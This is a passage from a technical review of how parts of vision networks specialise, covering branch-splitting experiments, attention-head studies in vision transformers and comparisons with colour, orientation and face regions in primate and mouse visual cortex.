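These criticisms affect what researchers can mean by a shape part or a texture part. Many of the textures that Geirhos and colleagues used for man-made objects are pictures of the object repeated, such as rows of bottles. A head that detects the outline of a single bottle would push the model towards the "texture" answer on such an image. Removing that head would reduce texture answers, so a researcher could mistake it for a texture head. The texture labels on CLIP heads, such as woven baskets and houndstooth, are ambiguous in the same way because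 these patterns are made of small repeated shapes.

Kim and colleagues tried to separate shape from texture more cleanly. They built a set of 6,000 images from ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. They scored shape and texture separately, using how high the right category ranked among all of a model's possible answers instead of counting only correct answers. On these images, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models showed a significant preference for shape. The balance depends partly on the chosen categories, since hourglasses might be easier to recognise than brain coral.

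For research on heads, separate scores for each feature type are more useful than a single ratio. A researcher could remove a supposed texture head and measure how much performance drops on surface patterns, small contours, whole outlines and colour. If it dropped as much on small contours as on surface patterns, "local detail" would be a more accurate label than "texture".

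## Training experiments that change how parts divide the work

Labelling parts, removing them and testing behaviour are all ways to study networks that have finished training. To find out what causes parts to specialise, researchers have to change the architecture, the task or the loss (the score that training is meant to reduce) and compare the resulting networks. In small networks with separate branches, different branches tend to learn different tasks, even when they differ only in their random starting weights. In vision transformers (ViTs), changes to training have altered where heads attend, but no experiment described here produced separate heads for colour, shape and texture.

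### Small networks that judge striped patterns

*What Matters in Branch Specialization?* (2021), a short workshop submission, uses networks small enough to train many times. Each network is trained to predict two properties of a Gabor patch, a 32-by-32-pixel image of stripes that fade out towards the edges. The network has two branches, which stay separate until a final linear layer combines their outputs.

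In the first network, the properties are the angle of the stripes and the average colour. One branch has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. The other has only two fully connected layers and roughly a third as many parameters. The researchers expected the convolutional branch to suit angle, because finding the angle requires something like edge detection, and the other branch to suit average colour. After training the network on both tasks, they set the output of one branch to zero and measured the resulting error.

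The tasks divided as expected in all ten runs. The mean squared error for angle was 0.0074 both in the intact network and with the convolutional branch alone. The fully connected branch alone had an error of 0.3367, the same as with both branches removed, so it contributed nothing to judging angle. The roles were reversed for colour. This is a complete double dissociation, which the removal experiments on ViTs have not shown for any pair of visual features. Changing how much each task counted in the loss did not move either task to the other branch. When the researchers trained the network on only one task, the branch unsuited to it stayed idle.

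A second network, with two identical convolutional branches, estimated angle and size. The researchers trained it either on both tasks at once or on one task at a time, switching every few epochs. The table shows the average angle error over five runs in each condition.

| Branches and training | Intact | Better branch alone | Weaker branch alone | Neither branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different branches, both tasks at once | 0.0074 | 0.0074 | 0.3367 | 0.3367 |
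| Identical branches, both tasks at once | 0.0079 | 0.0498 | 0.2724 | 0.3381 |
| Identical branches, switching every epoch | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | 0.3392 | 0.3392 |
| Identical branches, switching every 10 epochs | 0.0835 | 0.1247 | 0.2453 | 0.3397 |

(The first row covers ten runs and repeats the results above.)

Identical branches therefore still concentrate the angle task in one branch, though less completely when they learn both tasks at once. It is less clear whether the size task goes to the *other* branch. The researchers say it does, and if each task landed in a branch at random, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance of that happening in all five runs. But they call the branch that matters more for size "conv 1", and they report the lower angle error "with" conv 1. If that means conv 1 working alone, which fits the labels on their plots, the same branch did most of both tasks on average.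 If it means the network without conv 1, which fits their conclusion, the tasks were divided.

Switching tasks less often led the branches to share both tasks. The researchers had guessed this because networks with identical branches often used both when trained on only one task. To stop the network from forgetting one task while training on the other, they used elastic weight consolidation, which resists changes to weights an earlier task relied on. Switching every 20 epochs produced no more sharing than switching every 10. The slower schedule also made the intact network's error about 13 times as high as with switching every epoch, so some of the sharing may reflect incomplete learning rather than a stable division of labour.

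The bigger problem with applying the Gabor experiments to ViTs is that the networks in those experiments had to output angle, colour and size as separate answers. A ViT trained on class labels or captions has no separate colour task, so colour and shape matter only as far as they help with the overall answer. The experiments show that branches can separate tasks, which is easier than separating the features that serve a single task.

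### Identical branches with a single task

Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, studied that case. Their networks add up the outputs of several branches:

f(x) = v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_M(x)

All branches have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights. The classification model sums 16 branches, each a reduced version of ResNet-18 with about 80,000 parameters, and was trained as a whole on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

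Some branches came to dominate particular classes, and others became almost inactive on every image. Branches also divided up the images within a class. The images that branch 10 was most confident about tended to be close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, while those for branch 14 tended to show the whole body. The branches therefore specialised by class and viewpoint rather than by colour or edges.

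Where the branches merge may explain the difference from AlexNet. AlexNet's halves exchange results in the third layer, so one half can supply mostly colour while the other supplies edges. In Brokman and Gilboa's classifier, each branch must compute class scores from pixels on its own, and a branch that detected only colour would have little information for distinguishing a horse from a deer.

Their generative network came closer to a split by feature type. Each of its nine branches outputs a picture, and the generated image is the sum of these pictures and a blurred copy of the input. On faces, the outputs seemed to separate shiny reflections, diffuse light, hue and texture. On animals, separate outputs showed colour patterns, types of fur, whiskers and contours, or eyes and nose.

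However, the design encourages this. In the main version, a learned smoothing process first breaks the input into components of different scales and sends a different one to each branch. A branch that receives only fine detail will produce fur or whiskers. In an appendix, Brokman and Gilboa show that a similar separation appears when every branch receives the original image, but with lower quality. That version is better evidence, but the evidence for both versions consists of example pictures with the contrast increased for display, and the paper gives no measure of how cleanly the features separate.

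Their explanation starts from how training corrects the branches. For a single output with target y and loss L = ½(f(x) − y)², the gradient for a weight wₖ in branch k is

∂L/∂wₖ = (f(x) − y) × ∂vₖ/∂wₖ

The first factor is the error of the whole network, which is the same for every branch, and the second depends only on branch k. Suppose the target is 1 and branch A already outputs 0.9 while branch B outputs 0. Both branches receive an error of size 0.1, whereas B would receive an error of size 1 if it were trained alone. Once A gets the example right, the shared error is zero, so the example no longer changes B's weights.

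Brokman and Gilboa also ask how a change in one branch affects the training of another. In the same example, the cross term is

∂²L/∂wₖ∂wₗ = (∂vₖ/∂wₖ) × (∂vₗ/∂wₗ)

The cross term between two first-layer weights in different branches is zero whenever one of the branches does not react to its weight on a given input. In their trained classifier, most of these cross terms were close to zero, so each branch could learn its own solution with little effect on the others. They conjecture that this causes specialisation, though specialisation could equally cause the near-zero cross terms.

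The first part of the argument applies reasonably well to ViTs, since the final class token is also a sum and every direct contribution to it shares one error. The second part applies poorly because a head in layer 3 changes the input of every head in later layers. Neither part can be used to predict what each branch will take on, because discouraging duplicate work would produce a split between horses and ships just as readily as one between colour and edges.

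### Object heads and background heads

*Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* provides the most controlled comparison for large ViTs. The researchers trained nine ViTs from random weights, each as the vision encoder of a small multimodal language model. All nine had 32 layers of 16 heads and were trained on the same data with the same schedule. They differed only in how attention worked in 28 of the layers.

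In one model, every patch could attend to the whole image. In another, the 28 layers divided the image into separate windows of 64 patches, and each patch could attend only within its own window. Many multimodal models use windows to save computation. With full attention, some heads attended mainly to objects and others to the background. With windows, the heads' attention maps had grid-like patterns and looked more alike.

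To put a number on this, the researchers added up the attention that each patch receives from all the others in a given head. They then calculated A, the probability that a randomly chosen object patch receives more attention than a randomly chosen background patch, with ties counting half. The score for a head on one image is

SHS = max(A, 1 − A)

A score of 0.5 means the head does not separate objects from background, and 1 means it separates them perfectly in either direction. The SHS-Index averages this score over all images, layers and heads. It was 0.606 with full attention and 0.577 with windowed attention.

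Both values are near the bottom of the scale, and a higher value does not necessarily mean that heads divide the work. If every head favoured objects equally strongly, the index would be high even though all heads did the same thing. The formula also takes the maximum separately for each image, so a head with A = 0.6 on one photograph and A = 0.4 on the next scores 0.6 on both, despite having no consistent preference. The researchers report that heads keep their preference across the test images, but a head could score high without doing so.

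A second measure in the paper reflects the division of work more directly. In layers 9 to 21, 78.1% of heads in the full-attention model favoured objects on most images, compared with 72.9% in the windowed model. The windowed model's split was therefore slightly more even, though its heads leaned less strongly either way.

The windows themselves account for part of that weaker lean. Each patch's attention weights sum to one, and in a windowed layer they all stay inside the window. The 64 patches of any window therefore receive an average of exactly 1 each, whether the window shows a dog or empty sky. A head with full attention can give the dog's patches 3 each and the sky almost nothing. A windowed head cannot favour one window over another, so it can separate object from background only where a window contains both. The index would probably fall in windowed layers even if the heads' queries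 and keys scored patches the same way. Comparing the two models in only the four layers where both use full attention would remove this effect.

The researchers name three features of the design that affect the index:

- **Window isolation.** They replaced separate windows with sliding ones, which overlap, so that information can spread across the image over several layers.
- **Patch order.** A sliding window moves along a one-dimensional list of patches. When the list still followed the old windows, neighbours in the list could be far apart in the image. Listing the patches row by row keeps neighbours closer together.
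- **Softmax allocation.** They added a learned "sink" to each head, an extra term in the denominator of the softmax, so that a patch can leave some of its attention unspent when its window contains nothing useful.

The table gives the index at two points in training and the average score on 20 image benchmarks at the later one.

| Attention in the 28 layers | Index, step 6,000 | Index, step 8,000 | Benchmark average |
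|---|---|---|---|
| Separate windows | 0.578 | 0.577 | 37.35 |
| Separate windows, sink | 0.580 | 0.579 | 37.94 |
| Sliding, old order | 0.590 | 0.588 | 38.09 |
| Sliding, old order, sink | 0.595 | 0.597 | 39.13 |
| Sliding, row order | 0.586 | 0.600 | 38.80 |
| Sliding, row order, sink | 0.597 | 0.598 | 40.14 |
| Full attention | 0.606 | 0.606 | 40.92 |
| Full attention, sink | 0.614 | 0.611 | 39.95 |

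The gap between full attention and separate windows is steady throughout training, and so is the gain from sliding windows. Without a sink, however, switching the patches to row order lowered the index by 0.004 at step 6,000 but raised it by 0.012 at step 8,000. The sink's effect in the row-order model also changed sign between the two steps. Each design had only one training run, so differences of this size could be chance.

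Existing models show the same gap. Eleven encoders with full attention scored between 0.610 and 0.648, and five with windowed attention scored between 0.584 and 0.586. But four of those five come from different sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, which share a ViT design, and the fifth has the same dimensions, so this is close to a comparison with a single windowed design.

The index correlated with benchmark scores across eight of the nine designs (r = 0.86 at step 8,000, falling to 0.66 at step 10,000). The average distance over which heads attend predicted the ranking almost as well, with a rank correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.86 for the index. Both measures may largely reflect how much of the image a head can attend to.

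A removal test gave no evidence that the two kinds of head matter for different things. In the full-attention model, removing the eight heads that scored highest for objects lowered the average over 23 tasks by 1.25 points, and removing the eight that scored lowest lowered it by 1.07. But object heads could matter for counting and background heads for reading a page layout, and the average losses could still be equal. Such a double dissociation would show up only in the results for single tasks.

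Even a clear division between object heads and background heads would not be a division by feature type. An object head could copy a dog's colour, outline and texture together, and the attention weights would not show that it had done so.

### Heads that cover different regions

*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* changes the loss instead of the architecture. It builds on DINOv2, which trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network that receives a different view of the same image. The researchers trained a ViT-L with 16 heads per layer on ImageNet without labels and added two terms to the loss.

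For the first term, the teacher gets only the contents of a random box in the image. The student gets the whole image, but its last attention layer keeps only the five heads that attend most to the box, with their outputs multiplied by 16/5 to make up for the missing heads. The student must then match the teacher. For the second term, the teacher gets the image with the box masked out, and the student keeps the five heads that attend most to everything outside the box.

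This procedure probably amplifies small differences. A head that happens to attend slightly more to the upper left is chosen for boxes there, and training then makes it better at describing that area. Voss and colleagues proposed a similar feedback loop, but here the researchers built the selection step into the loss.

In the original model, the heads' attention, averaged over many images, mostly piled up in the centre. With both terms, different heads covered different places. In a photograph of doughnuts in front of a box, four heads each attended mainly to one doughnut and another head to the box. Entropy measures how widely attention spreads, with 1 for perfectly even attention:

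| Training | Average entropy of single heads | Entropy of the heads' combined attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.884 | 0.927 | 0.042 |
| DINOv2 with both terms | 0.749 | 0.917 | 0.167 |

The difference, which is zero if all heads attend to the same places and grows as they diverge, roughly quadrupled. Each head attended to a smaller area, but together the heads still covered nearly as much of the image as before.

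The narrower heads were better at outlining objects without further training, raising overlap with the true outlines from 63.7% to 67.3% on one dataset. Accuracy with a linear classifier on ImageNet fell slightly, from 82.6% to 81.8%. The researchers attribute this drop to ImageNet photographs usually having one main object near the centre.

These heads specialise by position. A head for the upper left passes on blue from a sky and brown from a bookshelf, so it mixes feature types much as the offset heads do. The researchers say that DINOv2's heads already specialise by content and that their method preserves this, but they measure only specialisation by position. An experiment could distinguish the two kinds by showing the model the same object at every position and in several colours. The output of a head that specialises by position should change mainly when the object moves, while that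 of a head that specialises by colour should change mainly when the colour does.

### Limiting what attention can send

AlexNet's split suggests that restricted communication drives specialisation. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, trained ViTs in which communication has a price. The model is ViT-Tiny, with 12 layers of three heads, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. After each head, a small encoder turns the head's output for a patch into the mean and variance of a normal distribution, draws a random sample from it, and decodes the sample before adding it to the residual stream. The loss is

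L = L_class + β Σ KL(q ‖ N(0, 1))

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, and the sum runs over all heads and patches. KL measures how far a message's distribution q is from a fixed standard distribution, and β sets how heavily the loss penalises that difference. If a head sends the same standard noise for every patch, it conveys no information and its KL is zero. A message with mean 1 and variance 1 has a KL of 0.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

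With no attention, the model processed each patch alone and still classified 69.2% of images correctly, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary ViT-Tiny. Accuracy rose steadily between these limits as the penalty on messages fell. Murphy counted a head as active if its message measured at least 0.01 nats for at least one patch in the validation images.

| Price β | Active heads (of 36) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
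| 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 36 |

At the highest penalty, the one remaining head's message to a patch seems to encode whether similar patches occur elsewhere in the image. Murphy tested this by copying a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places in the image. The message moved further in one direction as the number of copies increased, and this held across 1,024 randomly chosen patches. One of the heads at β = 4 responded the same way, but another did not.

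This head also recurs when the model is retrained, which has never been tested for most labelled heads. Murphy trained the β = 10 model three times from different random weights and matched the active heads by how they sorted the patches of the validation images. All three runs produced a head for repetition, and the heads agreed closely. This is some of the best evidence that a ViT head's role recurs on retraining, although repetition is a relation between patches and not a feature such as colour.

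At first sight, the results seem to contradict the hypothesis about restricted communication. Tight limits left one head active, with one narrow job, and heads became more varied as the limits loosened. A single active head can be very selective, but it has no other heads to divide the work with. In the windowed ViTs too, restricting attention went with weaker specialisation, at least by the researchers' index.

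Both experiments limit the exchange of information between patches, whereas AlexNet limited it between groups of filters and let information about neighbouring positions flow freely within each group. In Murphy's models, all heads still write to one shared residual stream, and each MLP block can mix whatever arrives there. The hypothesis makes no prediction about limits on exchange between patches.

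### Separate streams and routed experts

Researchers could test directly whether restricting exchange between groups of heads causes a split like AlexNet's. They could divide ViT-B's residual stream into two streams of 384 numbers, give each its own six heads and MLP block per layer, and let the streams exchange information only at chosen layers. They could then train versions with an exchange at every layer, every third layer or only at the end, several times each, and measure how colour and edge features divide between the streams. If restricted exchange causes the split, fewer exchanges should sharpen it, at least while the streams still merge early enough for each to rely on the other. If they merge only at the end, the streams might divide by class or viewpoint instead, like the branches of Brokman and Gilboa's classifier.

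Mixture-of-experts ViTs restrict exchange in another way, because each expert sees only the tokens that the router sends it. In the usual form, the output for token x is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ is an expert, gᵢ is the weight the router gives it, and the sum includes only the chosen experts. Brokman and Gilboa point out that such models rely on special routing and normalisation techniques to make each expert specialise, whereas AlexNet's halves did so without any. An even spread of work over experts may therefore come from the training rules, in contrast to the silent branches that appeared when nothing enforced a balance.

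The experiments above do not show how a ViT's experts divide the patches, since none of them includes a router. A router might choose experts by the class of the image, the position of the patch, or low-level features such as colour. One can compare these candidates by calculating the mutual information between each one and the choice of expert, but the result can be misleading because the candidates are often correlated in photographs. Suppose half the patches are blue and half are green, and 80% of the blue ones but only 20% of the green ones lie in the top half of the image. A router that sends the top half to expert 1 and the bottom half to expert 2 ignores colour. Yet expert 1 receives 80% of the blue patches, and the mutual information between expert and colour is about 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1. Repeating the calculation for patches at the same position gives zero, because the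 router uses only position.

Even if a router did sort patches by colour, one would still have to check whether each expert handles only colour. If the output of the expert for blue patches changes when the stripes on a blue patch turn from horizontal to vertical, that expert specialises in a kind of patch and not a kind of feature.

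## Comparison with biological visual systems

Animal brains also divide visual processing among parts that work in parallel. AlexNet's colour split most closely resembles the stripes in monkey visual cortex, some of which respond more to colour and others more to orientation. Convolutional networks have reproduced versions of two larger divisions, one between recognition and motion and one between faces and other objects. The nearest result in vision transformers (ViTs) comes from a study in which attention heads fell into groups for faces, whole figures and background. These groups correspond to parts of a scene rather than types of feature.

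### Colour and orientation stripes

Visual signals first reach the cortex in an area called V1, and many then pass to its neighbour, V2. Staining monkey cortex for the enzyme cytochrome oxidase reveals dark oval patches in V1, called blobs, with lighter regions between them, and thin dark stripes, thick dark stripes and pale stripes in V2. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* reviews the work of Livingstone and Hubel, who traced the connections between the two areas. They found that the thin stripes connect to the blobs, the pale stripes to the regions between blobs, and the thick stripes to a deeper layer of V1.

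Livingstone and Hubel (1987) argued that visual area V2 processes form, colour and stereoscopic depth in separate regions. In *Possible Parallel Visual Pathways Between the Lateral Pulvinar and V2 Thick/Thin Stripes in Macaques*, Takahata (2019) summarises the later view that thin stripes respond more to colour, pale stripes to form and orientation, and thick stripes to depth and the direction of movement.

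The contrast between thin and pale stripes resembles the one between AlexNet's two halves. *Branch Specialization* credits this analogy to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, but Voss and colleagues hesitated to claim an explicit parallel.

Human V2 also has stripes. *High-resolution quantitative and functional MRI indicate lower myelination* located thin stripes by comparing responses to colour with responses to brightness, and thick stripes by comparing responses to images with and without depth. *In vivo evidence of functional and anatomical stripe-based subdivisions* reports stripes in human V2 and V3. However, comparing thin and thick stripes separates colour from depth, so it does not test the division between colour and orientation that AlexNet shows.

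That division is also far from complete. According to *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception*, many cells that prefer a particular orientation also prefer particular wavelengths of light, so the cortex does not strictly separate colour from form. The review still concludes that some pathways process mainly colour and brightness while others process mainly contours. *A simpler primate brain*, a review of the marmoset visual system, reports that researchers still debate how V2 is organised in macaques.

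Thin stripes in V2 can therefore be "more responsive to colour" than pale stripes even if the difference is modest. Suppose 70% of the cells in thin stripes and 40% of those in pale stripes preferred some colours to others. The description would be accurate, but pale stripes would still contain many colour-selective cells, many of them also selective for orientation. A ViT head that carried some texture along with colour could be just as specialised as a thin stripe. V2 is a reasonable model for a partial concentration of features, but not for a strict split.

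### Two streams and the face areas

Textbooks usually describe two visual streams beyond V2. The ventral stream runs along the underside of the brain and supports object recognition, while the dorsal stream runs towards the top and supports the perception of location and movement. *Computational Advantages of Pathway Specialization for Object Recognition and Visually-guided Grasping* (Mirebrahimi, Plaut and Behrmann, 2026) also links the dorsal stream to visually guided action. Damage to the ventral stream can impair object recognition, and dorsal damage can impair motion perception.

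Some researchers count more than two streams, and others doubt that the boundaries are sharp. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways and their alignment to neural networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2024) describes a lateral stream that many researchers associate with motion and social information. *Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective* identifies object recognition and motion recognition as two basic computations, but reports that they are spread continuously over the cortex.

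Several regions in the ventral stream respond more to faces than to other objects. *The functional neuroanatomy of face perception* (Grill-Spector, Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses this network of face regions as a model for studying the whole stream. Patients such as PS, described in *Neural computations in prosopagnosia*, provide evidence that people need this network to recognise faces. PS developed a pure form of prosopagnosia, the inability to do so, after ventral-stream lesions.

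Networks fitted to the activity of single brain areas provide a different kind of evidence. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, a network fitted to the fusiform face area identified faces better than networks fitted to other areas and better than a network trained on a visual task. The fusiform face area therefore seems to contain especially useful information for telling faces apart, although this comparison does not show that the brain uses that information.

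Lesion evidence from a single patient provides at most half of a double dissociation. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* warns that even double dissociations can mislead when they are based on single lesions.

More importantly for ViTs, a face is an object category that combines colour, curves and texture. The streams also divide vision partly by how the animal uses the information. Only the stripes in V2 closely resemble branches for colour and edges.

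### Separate systems for faces and objects

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs et al. (2022) trained convolutional networks to recognise faces, objects or both, to test whether a network would develop something like a face system. Networks trained on one task did poorly on the other, while the network trained on both did well on each.

They then removed filters from the network trained on both tasks. Removing the filters that mattered most for faces harmed face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects had the opposite effect. This is a double dissociation in a network without built-in branches. The separation was clearest in the later layers, while the early layers served both tasks.

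Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told MIT News in *An optimized solution for face recognition*, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network." That is true of the architecture, but the training task required the network to tell individual people apart. Like the experiments with small Gabor networks, the result therefore concerns separate tasks rather than features that serve a single task.

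In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) avoided that objection by using a convolutional network trained without category labels. They silenced units that responded more to faces than to other images. Recognition tended to suffer more for categories that normally activated these units more strongly (r = −0.61, which accounts for about 37% of the variation between categories).

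The units in later layers also depended on those in earlier layers. When Prince and colleagues silenced face units in layers 1 to 5 only, the response to faces in layer 6 fell sharply compared with the response to other categories. They saw the same pattern for other categories of unit. A ViT could have similar groups across layers. Researchers could look for them by silencing colour heads in early layers and checking whether suspected colour heads in later layers lose more of their output than shape heads do.

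A unit's preference for faces is weaker evidence of specialisation than a selective loss in face recognition when the unit is removed. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, found units that responded selectively to faces over 15 other classes in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with randomly shuffled weights. Some units can therefore prefer faces before any training, so a study that reports only the preferences of heads or neurons needs an untrained network for comparison.

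### A network with two pathways

Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021), in *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, asked whether one training objective could produce both ventral-like and dorsal-like parts. They compared two 3D convolutional networks, whose filters cover time as well as space. One had a single pathway. The other split after its first convolutional layer into two identical pathways, which merged only at the end. Each of the two parallel pathways had half as many channels as the single pathway, so both networks had the same total number of output channels.

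Both networks learned, without labels, to predict an internal representation of the later part of a video from the earlier part. Bakhtiari and colleagues compared them with recordings from five visual areas of mice watching natural films. They cut the films into blocks and calculated how similar the responses to each pair of blocks were, both in a brain area and in a network layer. The area and the layer matched well if the same pairs were similar in both. This method, called representational similarity analysis, doesn't require matching single neurons to single units.

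The single-pathway network resembled the ventral areas, but it matched VISam, the most dorsal area, no better than an untrained network did. In the two-pathway network, one pathway resembled the ventral areas and the other the dorsal areas, and the match to VISam was much better than with a single pathway. However, the match to VISal, the other dorsal area, stayed about the same, and the match to two of the three ventral areas fell slightly.

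Bakhtiari and colleagues suggest that representations of shape and movement compete, because a network has to ignore movement to recognise a shape and ignore shape to recognise a movement. In a single pathway, the shape representation may dominate because it reduces the prediction error more, whereas two pathways allow both to form.

The training objective mattered as well as the pathways, because training on labelled actions produced a match only to the ventral areas.

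The mouse is a less certain standard than the monkey for this comparison, because its two streams are less distinct. Bakhtiari and colleagues placed each area A on a scale between VISlm, the most ventral area, and VISam:

V-score = r(A, VISlm) / [r(A, VISlm) + r(A, VISam)]

Here r is the similarity between two areas' responses. An area with similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets a ventral score of 0.6, and so does an area with similarities of 0.06 and 0.04, which hardly resembles either stream. The score can therefore be used to rank areas from ventral to dorsal, but it cannot be used to identify an area that belongs to neither stream. Bakhtiari and colleagues note that their grouping agrees with other research on which areas respond to motion.

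Because the two pathways start out alike, the design does not determine which becomes dorsal. In a follow-up, Bakhtiari and Richards (2022) first trained one pathway to estimate self-motion and then trained both together on prediction. This pretraining was enough to control which role each pathway took. The feedback loop proposed for AlexNet also requires an initial bias of this kind.

### Networks laid out on a sheet

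Topographic networks have no separate pathways. Instead, their units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex, and training favours layouts in which neighbours respond alike. Margalit, Lee and colleagues, in *A Unifying Principle for the Functional Organization of Visual Cortex*, developed the best-known example, the Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Network (TDANN). It is a convolutional network with a loss of the form

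L = L_task + α L_space

L_task trains the model to form useful visual representations. L_space is low when units close together on the sheet respond similarly, and α sets the weight of L_space. Margalit and colleagues compared the model with the primate ventral stream, from V1 to high-level areas, and report that it accurately predicts how several areas are organised.

*A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex* (2023) extended the approach to whole streams, comparing models with a large set of human brain scans covering the dorsal, lateral and ventral streams. Models trained separately for the behaviour associated with each stream fitted the brain poorly. A TDANN trained without labels reproduced the streams' responses, spatial separation and functional differences.

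Some clustering is inevitable in a TDANN, because L_space rewards it directly. But the results are still informative, because the loss does not specify which features should cluster or how the clusters should be arranged, and the network could have formed patches unlike those in the brain. A match shows that a preference for smooth layouts is sufficient to produce brain-like patches in a model, but not that the cortex develops its layout in the same way.

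### Routes for categories in AlexNet

The studies above look for groups of units. Two recent studies of AlexNet look for the connections needed to recognise each category, without assuming that the connections form separate groups.

In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) isolated a circuit for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They scored every weight by its estimated contribution to the category's output, then deleted the lowest-scoring weights until accuracy for that category fell below a threshold. On average, the resulting circuits kept 90.9% of the full network's accuracy and had a sparsity of 45.3%. If sparsity means the share of weights deleted, as the description of the method suggests, the average circuit still used more than half of the network's weights.

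Andrade and Konkle measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of weights in both by the number in at least one. Some pairs of categories had quite separate circuits, but most used very similar ones. The researchers favour a "routing" account, in which categories share much of their processing early on and follow increasingly separate routes later.

In *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) improved the method by pruning positive and negative weights separately and choosing how much to prune in each layer. The new circuits needed only 6% of the network and were about 2% more accurate than the full network. An average circuit kept about 93% of the weights in layer 1 but only 5.2% in layer 6, the first fully connected layer. In the later layers, many connections served almost only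 animate categories, such as animals, or almost only inanimate ones.

Layer 6 seems to combine many connections that serve few categories with a minority that serve a great many. The median connection appeared in only 3 of the 1,000 circuits, but if each circuit keeps 5.2% of the layer on average, connections must appear in 52 circuits on average. The mean can be this far above the median only if some connections are heavily shared.

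These routes differ from AlexNet's colour split. Two circuits that each keep 93% of layer 1 must share at least 86% of that layer, so nearly every category uses most of the early colour and edge filters. A network can separate feature types in its early layers and categories in its late layers, and finding one division does not imply the other. The pruning method could be adapted to ViTs to test whether categories rely on different heads, but testing whether feature types do would require outputs for colour or shape instead of object categories.

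### Clusters of heads and human gaze

The network results above all come from convolutional networks. For ViTs, the most detailed comparison with human vision uses eye movements. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, trained 36 small ViTs with 4, 8 or 12 layers and six heads per layer. They trained half on labelled images and half with DINO, which matches different views of the same image without labels. Each combination of depth and method had six training runs.

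The eye movements came from two earlier datasets. In one, 104 adults and children, half of them autistic, watched a 77-second video of people. In the other, 63 adults watched clips from a set of 200 films, cartoons and nature documentaries. Yamamoto and colleagues defined a head's "gaze" in each frame as the patch that received the most attention from the class token. They measured how far this point was from where people looked, and placed people and models in a shared space according to these distances.

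The 12-layer DINO models were the only group that did not differ significantly from non-autistic adults in distance from the typical human gaze (p = 0.10). The models trained on labels were much further from that gaze at every depth. The architecture was the same, so the training method must account for most of this difference.

The comparison used only the five best heads in each model. A 4-layer model has 24 heads and a 12-layer model has 72, so some of the improvement with depth could come from having more candidates. This cannot explain DINO's advantage, because the models trained on labels had as many heads. A non-significant difference also does not show that the heads attended to the same things the adults looked at.

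Yamamoto and colleagues then examined the layers whose attention was closest to human gaze, layers 7 and 8 of the 8-layer DINO models and layers 9 and 10 of the 12-layer ones. These layers contain 144 heads in total. They clustered the heads by the similarity of their attention maps, and more of the 24 statistical criteria they used supported three clusters than any other number.

| Cluster | Heads | Where the heads mainly attend |
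|---|---|---|
| G1 | 24 | Faces, especially that of the main character |
| G2 | 92 | Whole people, animals or objects, with sharp outlines |
| G3 | 28 | The background, including the edges of walls and ceilings |

On average, each six-head layer has one G1 head, about four G2 heads and one G3 head. In layers 9 and 10 of the 12-layer models, the heads closest to human gaze mostly belonged to the same small cluster. This suggests that similar roles reappear after retraining. It also fits the object and background heads found in other ViTs.

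The G1 heads attended to faces even more than people did. The table gives the median share of viewing time in three of the clips.

| | Eyes | Mouth | Whole face |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 heads | 42% | 32% | 92% |
| Non-autistic adults | 43% | 12% | 65% |
| Non-autistic children | 26% | 19% | 66% |

The match also depended on the type of film. It was good for films with human actors, weaker for cartoons and weakest for nature documentaries. In one clip, adults switched their gaze between two boys in conversation, while the G1 heads' attention stayed mostly on the boy whose face looked larger. The models processed each frame separately, so they had no information about who was moving or speaking.

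These clusters are not evidence of specialisation by feature type, because Yamamoto and colleagues neither examined what the heads copied nor removed any heads. When they showed the models simple displays with one odd item, attention in G1 and G2 went to that item whether it differed from the rest in colour, size, shape or orientation.

The published maps are averages over all the heads in a cluster, so they don't show whether the same heads respond to both colour and orientation. One G1 head could respond to the odd colour and another to the odd orientation, and the average would still highlight both. Mapping single heads on these displays would be a simple way to test for specialisation by feature type.

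*GazeFlow* (2026) reports a similar division in a transformer trained to predict where people look in first-person videos. Some of its heads focus on hands, some on the object in use and some on both. However, the grouping changes with the action in the video, so the heads' roles are less fixed than those of the clusters in DINO.

### Matching networks to brain areas

A more direct comparison would match particular heads or layers to particular brain areas. Researchers have done this for the layers of convolutional networks. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* found that early layers corresponded to low-level areas and later layers to high-level ones, in both the ventral and dorsal streams. An untrained network resembled the brain to some degree, but this ordering appeared only after training. The study matched brain areas to layers by depth rather than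 to units within a layer.

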